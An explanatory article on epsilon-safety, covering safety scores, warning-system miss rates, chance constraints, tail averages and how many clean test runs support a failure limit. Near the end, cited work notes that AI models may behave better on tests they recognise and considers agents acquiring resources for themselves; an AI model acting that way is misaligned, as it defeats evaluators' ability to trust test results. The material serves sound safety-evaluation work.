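# Epsilon-safety for agents and for warning systems: probability limits on a safety score

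## Safety scores, thresholds and what epsilon stands for

Epsilon-safety, or ε-safety, is a limit on the probability that a system fails, used in robotics and machine learning. Someone chooses a safety score, which is a number that measures how a situation turned out, and sets a threshold that the score should not cross. Epsilon (ε) is the largest probability of failure that the user will accept. The term applies to both agents and warning systems. An agent is a system that acts in the world, such as a self-driving car or a robot arm, and it is ε-safe if its situations turn out unsafe with probability at most ε. A warning system is ε-safe if it fails to give a warning in an unsafe situation with probability at most ε. With ε = 0.05, the agent may be unsafe in one situation out of twenty, while the warning system may miss one unsafe situation out of twenty.

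The warning version appeared first. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) defined it in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, a preprint dated 28 September 2021, for robots that run on learned software. The reliability of such software is hard to ensure, and data on its dangerous failures is expensive to collect. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2022) kept the same definition when they presented the work at the Workshop on the Algorithmic Foundations of Robotics. An extended version followed in 2023, and Luo's curriculum vitae lists it as invited to a special issue of the *International Journal of Robotics Research* for the workshop's best papers. The preprint reached its fifth version on 2 January 2024.

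*Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022), a survey of methods for putting error limits on forecasts, presents the agent and warning versions together. Sun credits Luo and colleagues with the warning version and names no earlier source for the agent version.

### A car that must keep its distance

Suppose a car in traffic should stay at least 10 metres from every other vehicle. Whether it does so over the next three seconds depends on its own driver and on everyone nearby. The true future, Z, is the paths that the car and the other vehicles will take in those seconds if no warning interrupts them. Luo and colleagues include the condition about warnings in their set-up. It matters because a driver who hears an alarm and brakes brings about a different future from the one the alarm was about.

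The safety score f(Z) turns this future into a single number. Here it is the smallest gap, in metres, between the car and any other vehicle. If the gap shrinks from 18 metres to 8 and then opens again, f(Z) is 8. The threshold, f₀, separates safe scores from unsafe ones and is 10 in this case. Since 8 is less than 10, the situation was unsafe, even though no vehicles collided.

People choose both the score and the threshold, and every later statement about safety depends on those choices. Luo and colleagues mention time to collision as another possible score for a car. For an aircraft, they suggest the negative of how far its orientation is from the ideal one, and for a robot that stacks boxes, the probability that the stack will stand. Their driving experiments used a weighted distance, in which a vehicle straight ahead counts as closer than one the same distance away to the side. The weighting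 depends on the car's speed. On that scale they set the threshold at 25 for some tests on one collection of recorded drives and at 3.5 on another, and neither number translates directly into metres. "0.05-safe" means little to anyone who does not know the score and the threshold behind it. In the simple example, raising the threshold from 10 metres to 15 would make more situations count as unsafe for the same car on the same road.

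The car has to act before Z happens, when f(Z) is still unknown, so it uses a prediction, Y, computed from what its sensors show now. Y can take the same form as Z, as when a simulator draws the likely paths of all the vehicles, or it can contain much less information, such as only the direction in which each vehicle is moving. The alarm depends on the surrogate score g(Y), a number computed from this prediction. When Y has the same form as Z, the natural choice is to apply the same function to both, so that g(Y) is the smallest gap in the predicted paths. Otherwise, the system's designer has to devise a different function for g. In a second experiment, with a robot that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues used a neural network's estimate of the probability that a grip would succeed as the surrogate score. The true outcome was whether the grip succeeded.

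This leaves two thresholds. The safety threshold f₀ applies to the true score and defines what counts as unsafe, while the alarm threshold applies to the surrogate score and determines when the alarm sounds. If predictions were perfect, both could be set at 10 metres. But a predicted gap of 12 metres might turn out to be 9, and an alarm set at 10 would not sound in that unsafe situation. An alarm set at 14 would sound, but it would also sound when a predicted 12 metres turns out to be a harmless 13. Luo and colleagues choose the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a method that derives error guarantees from the rank of a new case among comparable past ones.

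### The unsafe event

Write U for the unsafe event, the event that the safety score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. For the car, U happens when f(Z) is below 10. The two definitions then take one line each:

- An agent is ε-safe if P(U) ≤ ε.
- A warning system is ε-safe if P(no alarm | U) ≤ ε.

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". The agent's probability is taken over all situations, and the warning system's over only the unsafe ones. Luo et al. and Sun write the same conditions as a probability of at least 1 − ε that things go well. Where both limits appear, ε_a is the agent's and ε_w is the warning system's.

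Neither property implies the other. A cautious car whose gap drops under 10 metres in 2% of situations is 0.05-safe as an agent, even if it has no alarm. A recklessly driven car that gets too close in 40% of situations is not 0.05-safe, but its alarm can be if it misses only one in a hundred of those approaches.

Stating both definitions through U also lets them cover scores that measure danger, where high values are unsafe, as well as safety scores such as the gap between cars. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) simulated test flights that became unsafe once the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g in either direction, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Putting a minus sign in front of the size of the acceleration turns this danger score into a safety score with a threshold of −0.5. An acceleration of 0.6 g becomes −0.6, which is below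 the threshold. In general, if a danger score d is unsafe above d₀, then −d is a safety score that is unsafe below −d₀. The unsafe situations and all the probabilities stay the same.

Feldman and colleagues tried this score on the aircraft's current state and on its predicted state a quarter of a second ahead. The predicted version, a surrogate score, separated safe flights from unsafe ones better than the current acceleration did.

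Sun's survey shows what can go wrong without such care. Both of its definitions use the same inequality, a score at or below its threshold, but it marks the safe outcome for agents and the situation that calls for an alarm for warning systems. If both definitions were applied literally to a single score, the warning system would have to sound whenever the agent was safe. The intention is clear enough, and reversing the sign of the score in one definition fixes the problem. Sun also differs from Luo and colleagues on whether a score equal to the threshold is unsafe, which matters only if the score has a nonzero probability of equaling the threshold.

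The letters also vary between papers. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study safety filters, which check a robot's planned action and replace it with a safer one if a danger score is too high. A refusal by the filter corresponds to the alarm, and they write δ for the limit on misses. ε is easy to misread in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), where α is the limit on misses and ε is the cutoff on the predicted probability of failure. The robot goes ahead with an action only if that probability is below ε. Raising ε lets more actions through, but its value does not guarantee a limit on how many unsafe actions get through.

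### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose a recorder logs 1,000 situations from the car's trips. The alarm runs in the background and the driver cannot hear it, so no warning alters the outcome. The log might look like this:

| | Gap fell below 10 m | Gap stayed at 10 m or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| No alarm | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

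The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe situations in which no alarm sounds, here 1 out of 20, or 5%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe situations in which an alarm sounds, here 98 out of 980, or 10%. Mootz and colleagues count the same two rates for their filters, as the share of hazardous actions that the filter accepts and the share of safe ones that it refuses. The names are easy to mix up. Sun introduces the warning guarantee as one about the false positive rate, but the formula that follows limits false negatives.

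A warning system's ε limits the share of unsafe situations that the system misses. If 20 of 1,000 situations are unsafe, one miss is a failure rate of 5%, rather than the 0.1% you would get by dividing by all 1,000. Feldman and colleagues count a miss whenever no alarm has sounded by a quarter of a second before the flight becomes unsafe, since a pilot needs time to react.

The base rate, β, is the probability of the unsafe event when no warning is given. In the log it is about 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Under the agent definition, a car that drives without warnings is ε-safe exactly when β is at most ε. The miss rate does not depend on how common unsafe situations are. Deleting half of the 980 safe situations from the log would raise the share of unsafe ones from 2% to about 3.9%, but the alarm would still have missed 1 unsafe case out of 20. Luo and colleagues see this as a practical advantage,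 because an engineer can collect mostly dangerous cases without invalidating the guarantee on misses. When they removed safe examples from their driving data to raise the share of unsafe ones, the alarm performed much as before.

All these shares come from counting, whereas ε limits a probability, and a short log can make a system look safer than it is. Luo and colleagues note that even if a fixed warning system catches 30 out of 30 dangerous situations, this does not prove that its miss rate is under 5%. A system that misses 5% of unsafe situations, independently of one another, will still catch 30 in a row with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

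### When past cases can stand in for new ones

Using past unsafe situations to make a guarantee about the next one requires an assumption that connects them, which here is exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable if their joint probability is the same in every order. For example, suppose four recorded drives, exactly one of them unsafe, are put in random order. The drives are exchangeable because the unsafe one is equally likely to be in any position. But they are not independent, because anyone who learns that the first drive was unsafe knows that the other three were safe.

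Most statistical guarantees in machine learning rest on the stronger assumption that cases are independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. Such cases are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent, as the four drives show. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) identifies exchangeability as the fundamental property that conformal prediction requires.

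A small example shows why exchangeability is enough. Take three past unsafe situations and one new one, each with a surrogate score, and suppose that no two scores are equal. If the four are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one has it with probability 1/4. An alarm that sounds for every score up to the highest of the three past ones will therefore miss the new situation with probability 1/4, however good or bad the predictions are. This is a poor alarm, but its miss rate is known in advance from only three examples.

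Real driving can break the assumption. If the past cases come from dry summer roads and the new one from an icy road in January, the new case differs from the others and its place in the order matters. Mootz and colleagues state that their scores are exchangeable if the cases come independently from one distribution and the scoring rule was fixed before anyone looked at the past cases used for calibration. The second condition is easier to overlook. If an engineer adjusts the surrogate score until it does well on those cases, their scores are no longer exchangeable with the new case's score, because the rule was fitted to them and not to the new case.

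Luo and colleagues concede that exchangeability is a strong assumption, though weaker than the usual one. Moments from a single drive resemble one another, so they are not independent. But any one of them can be exchangeable with past moments that each come from a different drive, provided that all the drives are of the same kind. In their driving experiments, Luo and colleagues therefore took one trajectory at random from each recorded scene. The limit on misses requires only the unsafe cases to be exchangeable with one another, as Mootz and colleagues state in their theorem. A warning system's guarantee therefore still holds if only the base rate changes, but it can fail if the kind of danger changes.

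## The definition for an agent

Sun writes the agent version with Z for the agent's state, φ for the score and φ₀ for the threshold. For some ε strictly between 0 and 1, the agent is ε-safe if

P[φ(Z) ≤ φ₀] ≥ 1 − ε.

Low scores are the safe ones here, so φ has to be a danger score, and U is the event φ(Z) > φ₀.

Sun gives no example, but the definition could apply to a hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to the wards. Its danger score could be the greatest force, in newtons, with which it hits anyone or anything during a delivery. With a threshold of 50 newtons and ε = 0.01, the robot is ε-safe if each delivery has at least a 99% chance of a score of 50 newtons or less.

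### The quantile form

The same condition can be written as a limit on a quantile. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the (1 − ε)-quantile of a random number as the smallest value that the number stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. If q is this quantile for the danger score, the agent is ε-safe exactly when q ≤ φ₀.

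To see why, suppose first that the agent is ε-safe. Then the score is at most φ₀ with probability at least 1 − ε. Since q is the smallest value for which this holds, q ≤ φ₀. Conversely, suppose that q ≤ φ₀. Any score that is at most q is also at most φ₀, so P(φ ≤ φ₀) ≥ P(φ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − ε, and the agent is ε-safe.

The quantile also shows the agent's safety margin. If the robot's 0.99-quantile is 42 newtons, it is 8 newtons below the threshold, and the robot would still be 0.01-safe if the hospital lowered the threshold to 42. In finance, the same quantile of a loss is called value at risk. Robotics researchers have adopted the term, as in the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024).

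### Chance constraints

Researchers in optimisation and control had used this condition for decades before Sun's survey, under the name of chance constraint. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, write the general problem as choosing the decision x that costs least while

P(f(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ξ stands for everything random. For the hospital robot, x could be its speed and braking settings, ξ the people and trolleys it meets, and f the peak force minus 50. Sun's definition is a test that a given agent passes or fails. A chance constraint puts the same test inside a search, so that an engineer can look for the fastest robot among all those that are 0.01-safe.

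The idea came from the heating-oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) formulated the first such problem in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, and Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recounted its history in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. Standard Oil of New Jersey needed a plan for making, storing and distributing heating oil when demand depended on the weather. The researchers first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, but this unrealistically treated it as an enemy that could foresee the company's moves and wished it harm. The company's policy was to supply all demand, but demand in some winters would exceed what it could deliver, and the researchers found that this had already happened several times. They wanted to express the policy as a rule that would "hold almost all, but not all, the time".

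Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, likewise describe a chance constraint as a compromise, because enforcing a requirement for every value of the uncertain data could be too costly or impossible.

### What a specification has to settle

Anyone who wants to call an agent ε-safe has to choose a score, a threshold, a value of ε and the set of situations the probability covers.

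The score determines which harms count. A delivery robot that never bumps anyone can still block a fire door or spill the medicine. Geng and Xie distinguish individual chance constraints, which limit the probability of each failure separately, from a joint constraint, which requires avoiding all the failures at once with probability 1 − ε. If the hospital sets a limit of 0.01 on each of three failures, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 0.03. To keep that chance within 0.01, the hospital could divide the 0.01 among the three, though a good division is usually hard to find. Alternatively, it could subtract each threshold from its danger score and use the largest of the three differences as a single score.

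The threshold does not have to involve injury. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. One of their simulated agents crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 16 tiles, and every visit to an icy tile adds 1 to a total. The limit is 5.5, so a run becomes unsafe on the sixth visit. Another agent is a walking machine that must not use more than 150 units of battery energy. In both cases ε is 0.02.

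The source of ε varies by industry. He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population" for self-driving cars. The second figure comes from a survey and is a level of risk that half of the respondents would accept. The units differ, so the numbers alone do not show which limit is stricter. An aircraft exactly at its limit would have a risk of about 10⁻⁸ on a ten-hour flight. Converting the figure for cars would require knowing how much each person travels in or near them.

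The definition also has to specify what the probability ranges over, such as moments or whole deliveries. Suppose every delivery takes 100 seconds, and one robot presses too hard on something for one second of each delivery. Another robot presses too hard throughout one delivery in a hundred and is otherwise harmless. Both are unsafe in 1% of moments, but the first is unsafe in every delivery and the second in only 1% of them. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) takes the probability over whole runs. Its condition requires a robot to stay in its safe set at every step of a run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ corresponds to ε.

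Averaging over users can hide a high risk to a few of them. Suppose the hospital has 100 wards with equal numbers of deliveries. In 99 of them the robot bumps too hard in 0.1% of deliveries, but in the last ward, which has an awkward doorway, it does so in 60%. The overall rate is about 0.7%, so the robot is 0.01-safe for the hospital as a whole. The nurses in the last ward would want a limit on the conditional probability of a hard bump, given that the delivery is to them. Charnes and colleagues pointed out in 1972 that a chance constraint can use either a total or a conditional probability.

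### One robot, per delivery and per day

Now suppose the robot exceeds 50 newtons in 0.5% of deliveries and makes 40 deliveries a day. Judged per delivery, it meets ε = 0.01. To judge it per day, let Z be the whole day and φ(Z) the force of its hardest bump. If the deliveries are independent, the chance that all 40 stay within 50 newtons is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%. The robot therefore has about an 18% chance of an unsafe day, which is 18 times the limit.

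To be 0.01-safe per day, the robot would have to exceed the threshold in no more than about one delivery in 4,000. This result depends on the deliveries being independent. If all the hard bumps fell on the same few days, perhaps because a sensor was dirty, the daily figure could be as low as 0.5%. It cannot exceed 40 × 0.5%, or 20%, however the bumps are distributed. The same robot can have different probabilities per delivery and per day, so a claim that it is "0.01-safe" needs a unit as well as a score and a threshold.

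### Three other limits on danger

A stricter rule would forbid the agent from ever leaving its safe set. Sun's definition excludes this case because it requires ε to be greater than zero. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must keep a minimum distance at every time step, even while it is learning. It also mentions a 2012 demonstration in which a quadrotor learned in flight and was guaranteed to stay within altitude bounds. Such guarantees are feasible for systems that engineers can model well. In a hospital corridor, though, someone can step out of a doorway too late for any moving robot to stop. Majumdar and Pavone remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) that a car built never to crash would stay in the garage. He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that anyone has been able to prove crash-free in real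 driving.

Many researchers instead limit the expected cost. Each step of a run has a cost, and the average total over many runs must stay below a budget. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is one of the most popular formulations, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as the expected reward that the agent is already learning to maximise. But the average is a poor measure of how often runs go badly wrong. On the frozen lake, an agent that visits no icy tiles in 90% of runs and 40 in the other 10% has an average of 4, which is under a budget of 5.5. Yet it exceeds 5.5 in 10% of runs, five times as often as ε = 0.02 permits. An agent can also be 0.02-safe but over budget on average. If runs are long enough, it might visit no icy tiles in 99% of them and 1,000 in the remaining 1%, which gives an average of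 10.

Mestres and colleagues note that the two limits are not equivalent, although a suitable cost can make a limit on the average imply one on the probability. For example, if the cost is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of exceeding 5.5 is at most the average divided by 5.5. An average of 0.11 icy tiles would therefore guarantee ε = 0.02. This requirement is very strict, since an agent that visits exactly one icy tile in every run would fail it without ever coming near 5.5.

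A cost of 1 when the agent first fails and 0 at every other step fits better, because the average total cost per run is then the probability of failure. The 2025 survey calls this average "essentially" the probability because researchers often discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 200 counts for 0.13, so an agent that failed at that step in 14% of its runs would still keep its average discounted cost under 0.02.

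The remaining alternative limits the average of the worst outcomes, known as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. For ε = 0.01 and 1,000 equally likely deliveries, this is the average force of the ten hardest bumps. The tail average is never lower than the (1 − ε)-quantile, as Nemirovski and Shapiro explain, so an agent that keeps it at or below φ₀ is also ε-safe. But an ε-safe agent can have a tail average above φ₀, and the main objection to the definition centres on this difference.

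### Equally often, but much worse

As an example, two hospital robots have the same threshold of 50 newtons and the same ε of 0.01. The table shows what happens in 1,000 equally likely deliveries.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force in 990 deliveries | 20 N | 20 N |
| Peak force in the other 10 | 60 N | 2,000 N |
| Share of deliveries above 50 N | 1% | 1% |
| 0.99-quantile | 20 N | 20 N |
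| Average over all deliveries | 20.4 N | 39.8 N |
| Average of the worst 1% | 60 N | 2,000 N |

Majumdar and Pavone object to chance constraints in robotics because changing the severity of an outcome that is already above the threshold does not affect whether the constraint holds. A robot that sometimes knocks people slightly harder than it should and a robot that can break bones can both be 0.01-safe, with equal quantiles. The limit also gives an agent trained under it no reason to reduce the damage once it has crossed the threshold. In the frozen lake example, stepping on a seventh icy tile, or a seventieth, does not change the number of unsafe runs.

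Limiting the expected cost does not automatically solve the problem. Both robots average less than 50 newtons, so a limit of 50 on the average would accept both. A limit of 30 would reject robot B, but it would also reject a robot that touches something with a force of 35 newtons in every delivery and never exceeds the threshold.

The objection does not apply when the harm is a yes-or-no event. Majumdar and Pavone accept chance constraints for such events and give collisions with obstacles as an example. He et al. make a similar simplification when they assign every unsafe scenario a value of 1, which turns their expected-cost formula into a failure rate. Their general formula would allow worse failures to count for more. How far the objection applies to collisions therefore depends largely on whether the people who write the specification are willing to treat a scratch and a fatal crash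 as the same event.

### More thresholds or a tail average

One reply is to keep the definition but apply it at several thresholds. The hospital could allow forces above 50 newtons in at most 1% of deliveries and forces above 200 newtons in at most 0.01%. Robot A passes both tests, while Robot B fails the second because it exceeds 200 newtons a hundred times as often as allowed. But someone has to choose and defend each additional threshold and its probability limit, and checking a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes roughly a hundred times as many deliveries as checking a limit of 1 in 100. Severity also makes no difference above the highest threshold, so a hit of 250 newtons counts the same as one of 2,000.

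The other reply is to limit the tail average, which depends on the size of every outcome in the worst share. Tangri and Calliess give a formula for it that goes back to work in finance:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/ε) · E[max(φ − η, 0)] }.

Here E stands for the average and η is a trial cutoff. The (1 − ε)-quantile is always a best choice of η. With η = 20, robot A exceeds the cutoff by 40 newtons in 1% of deliveries, so the average excess is 0.4 newtons. Dividing by 0.01 and adding 20 gives 60 newtons, as in the table. The same steps give 2,000 for robot B. The average excess also equals the sum of the probabilities of exceeding every level above η, so the tail average in effect combines infinitely many thresholds into one number.

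Bank regulators have already made this change, replacing value at risk with expected shortfall in the revised rules for banks' own risk models. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, describes expected shortfall as making up for value at risk's shortcomings on extreme losses. According to BIS's *Revised market risk framework*, the weaknesses of the earlier rules had left banks with too little capital before the financial crisis.

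If the hospital limits the tail average to 50 newtons, it has to reject robot A along with robot B, although A is 0.01-safe. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2025) calls the tail average the tightest convex inner approximation of a chance constraint when the underlying requirement is convex. Of the stricter convex substitutes, which are easier to optimise, it therefore excludes the fewest agents that the chance constraint would accept, but it still excludes some. The hospital could raise the limit to 100 newtons and accept robot A, but that limit would no longer guarantee that the robot stays under 50 newtons in 99% of deliveries, so the hospital would have to keep the original condition as well.

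It is hard to tell from experiments how much performance an agent loses by accounting for the severity of violations. In a simulated navigation task, Tangri and Calliess compared an agent that limited the tail average with one that limited the frequency of violations directly. The first earned an average reward of 6.4 and exceeded the cost limit in 1.5% of runs. The second earned 12.1 but exceeded the limit in 6% of runs, three times the permitted 2%. Some of its extra reward therefore came from breaking the rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accounting for severity.

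A tail average also depends on outcomes that may never occur in tests. If one of robot A's deliveries in 10,000 ended in a bump of 10,000 newtons instead of 60, its tail average would rise from 60 to about 159 newtons. About 90% of trials of 1,000 deliveries would not include such a bump.

Finally, averaging only makes sense if equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in harm. Suppose the worst 1% of robot C's deliveries are split evenly between 60 and 140 newtons, while robot D's are all at 105. C has the lower tail average, 100 against 105. If the hospital squares the forces first, perhaps because injury rises faster than force, C comes out worse, with 11,600 against 11,025. ε-safety doesn't have this problem, because squaring both the forces and the threshold leaves the same deliveries on the unsafe side. Majumdar and Pavone avoid it by requiring all costs to be in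 money, which suits repairs and delays. A hospital that cannot agree on a price for injuries to patients can still agree that at most one delivery in 10,000 should hit anyone with more than 200 newtons, which requires only a second threshold.

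## Showing that an agent keeps within its limit

Once the hospital has chosen a force threshold and a value of ε, it has to find out whether its robot meets them. Nobody can measure P(U) directly, because most of the deliveries it covers have not happened yet. An engineer can instead test the robot and count failures, make it plan with a safety margin, or check each action just before the robot takes it.

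### Runs without a failure

Suppose the robot makes n test deliveries and never exceeds 50 newtons. If each delivery is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a robot that is over its limit, p is greater than ε, so the chance is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. The hospital can therefore pick a small number δ and run enough tests that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ.

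A robot that is over the limit then passes with probability at most δ. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). With ε and δ both at 0.05, this means n ≥ 58.4, so 59 deliveries without a failure support the claim "at most 5%" with 95% confidence. When δ is 0.05 and ε is small, the required n is close to 3/ε, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Limit ε | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
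|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

At 40 a day, 3 million deliveries would take the robot about 205 years. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying agents trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same relation to calculate the limit from the number of runs. After N runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − δ^(1/N) at confidence 1 − δ, so about 45 such runs support a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

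The 95% is the test's minimum chance of rejecting a robot that is over the limit, not the probability that a robot that passes is safe. If a supplier sends in 1,000 robots that are all over the limit, up to about 50 will pass on average, and all of those will be unsafe.

A robot that exceeds the threshold in only 1% of deliveries, a fifth of the permitted rate, still has a 45% chance of failing the test by exceeding it at least once in 59 runs. The hospital could allow one failure, but it would then need 93 runs, or 124 if it allowed two. It has to choose the rule before testing starts. If it repeats the 59-run test until the robot passes, a robot with a failure rate of 5% has about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. *CORE-RL* recommends adding runs only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the tester then has to correct for checking the data repeatedly.

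The number of runs needed also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for AI regulation that uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. If no run fails, this inequality requires 600 runs to support a failure rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence, about ten times as many as the exact formula. For a rate of at most 1%, it requires about 15,000 runs instead of 299. The paper concedes that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are in fact safe enough.

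### What a clean record leaves out

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. He and colleagues list two other sources of error. The test scenarios may be less varied than real ones or occur in different proportions, and the system may behave differently in the test than in use. Running the same test more times does not reduce either of these errors.

They also suggest reducing the number of runs by proving mathematically that the system is safe in some scenarios and sampling only the rest. If a proof covered 99.9% of the robot's deliveries, the remaining 0.1% could fail at a rate of one in a thousand and the overall rate would still be one in a million. Testing would then take 2,995 clean runs instead of 3 million. The saving depends on knowing that the uncovered deliveries make up only 0.1% of the total.

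Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much can be learned when testers try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model and get none. Such a clean record on 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The test therefore provides good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Kaur adds that models can hold back on tests they recognise, in which case a clean record is weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

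The claim a test record supports also depends on how the agent can act unsafely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources for itself, so the unsafe event is success. The task has several milestones, and testers start the agent at each one to see whether it gets past it. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, these 40 failures are still compatible, at 97.5% confidence, with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone.

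If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record supports a completion probability of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports the 1% claim for no more than 10 attempts. Both figures also require that the agent's chances of success in deployment never exceed its chances in the test, whatever has happened so far. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this.

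### Why a conformal bound below the threshold is not a certificate

Counting failures ignores how close the safe runs came to the threshold. Conformal prediction uses the scores themselves. Sort the danger scores of n test runs from lowest to highest and take the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If a new run is exchangeable with the tests, its score is at most this value with probability at least 1 − ε, by the same argument about ranks as in the earlier example with three past cases. For ε = 0.05, 19 runs are enough, and the bound is then the highest of the 19 scores.

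Suppose the robot's hardest bump in 19 deliveries was 46 newtons, below its limit of 50. By the formula for failure-free runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its chance of exceeding the limit on a delivery is at most 14.6%. This is too weak to show that the robot is 0.05-safe, and it would be a mistake to infer 0.05-safety from a 95% probability that the next delivery stays within 46 newtons.

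The 95% covers the 19 tests and the new delivery together, so it can't be applied to the new delivery alone once the tests have set the bound at 46. If a robot is unsafe in 10% of deliveries, all 19 test deliveries are safe in about 13.5% of test series (0.9¹⁹), and the bound then lands below 50 newtons. After any such series, the next delivery exceeds the bound with probability at least 10%, twice the stated 5%. The 5% still holds on average over all test series, because in the others the bound lands above 50 and the next delivery exceeds it less often. Someone who trusts the bound only when it is below φ₀ is therefore selecting the series in which it came out too low.

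More data does not help when the failure rate is near the limit. With 59 runs, the bound is the 57th smallest score, so it can be below φ₀ even if two deliveries were unsafe. A robot whose failure rate is just over 5% would pass this check about 43% of the time, but would pass the failure-free test less than 5% of the time.

Lindemann and colleagues' survey of conformal methods for verification and control describes a correction that uses a higher-ranking score as the bound, so that the bound also holds with a chosen confidence over the test data. With 1,000 runs, ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the corrected bound is the 990th smallest score instead of the 951st. If that score is below φ₀, the robot has a valid certificate. This correction relies on Hoeffding's inequality. For the same ε and confidence, an exact calculation needs only 59 runs with the highest score as the bound, which is equivalent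 to the failure-free test.

### Planning with a margin

As an alternative to testing, engineers can change the robot's behaviour so that errors in its predictions rarely lead to an unsafe outcome. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) presents such a method for vehicles that move among pedestrians. The method requires recordings of how people walk and any program that predicts where they will go next. Engineers train the program on some of the recordings and test its predictions on others. For each prediction in the test, they measure the distance between the predicted position and the true one, and they use the k-th smallest error as the safety margin.

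If a car must stay at least 2 metres from everyone and the margin is 0.7 metres, the planner considers only routes that stay at least 2.7 metres from every predicted position. As long as a prediction is wrong by no more than 0.7 metres, the true distance is at least 2 metres. For a danger score, the predicted score plus the margin must be at or below φ₀. If the score is not a distance, the planner multiplies the margin by the most the score can change per metre of error.

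A drive has many steps, and a bad prediction at any of them could be dangerous. Lindemann and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability equally among the steps. If 5% is permitted for a run of 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%, and the engineers need at least 399 recordings to obtain a finite margin. The car makes a new plan at every step and carries out only its first move. If a plan that respects the margins exists at every step, the car stays safe throughout the run with probability at least 95%, on average over the recordings that set the margins. In that sense, it is 0.05-safe per run.

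The test used a crossing with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The pedestrians had random starting points, destinations and speeds. Of 2,600 recorded trajectories, 1,000 were used to train the predictor, 1,500 to set the margins and 100 for testing. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with a new plan every half second. The permitted failure probability was 5%, which allows an average of 5 failures in 100 runs. The car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of the 100 test runs.

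Lindemann and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the experiment did not fully meet the theorem's conditions. They divided the 5% by 30, although each run had 60 steps, because they had too few recordings. This made the margin the second largest of the 1,500 errors instead of the largest. For each number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest margin from any point in the run. And they let the planner break the safety constraint with a penalty, because the car in the simulator did not move exactly like the one in the planner's equations. The result is still good evidence about this car at this crossing, because one failure in 100 independent runs satisfies the 93-run rule. It therefore supports a failure probability of at most 5%, at 95% confidence, without any theorem about planning.

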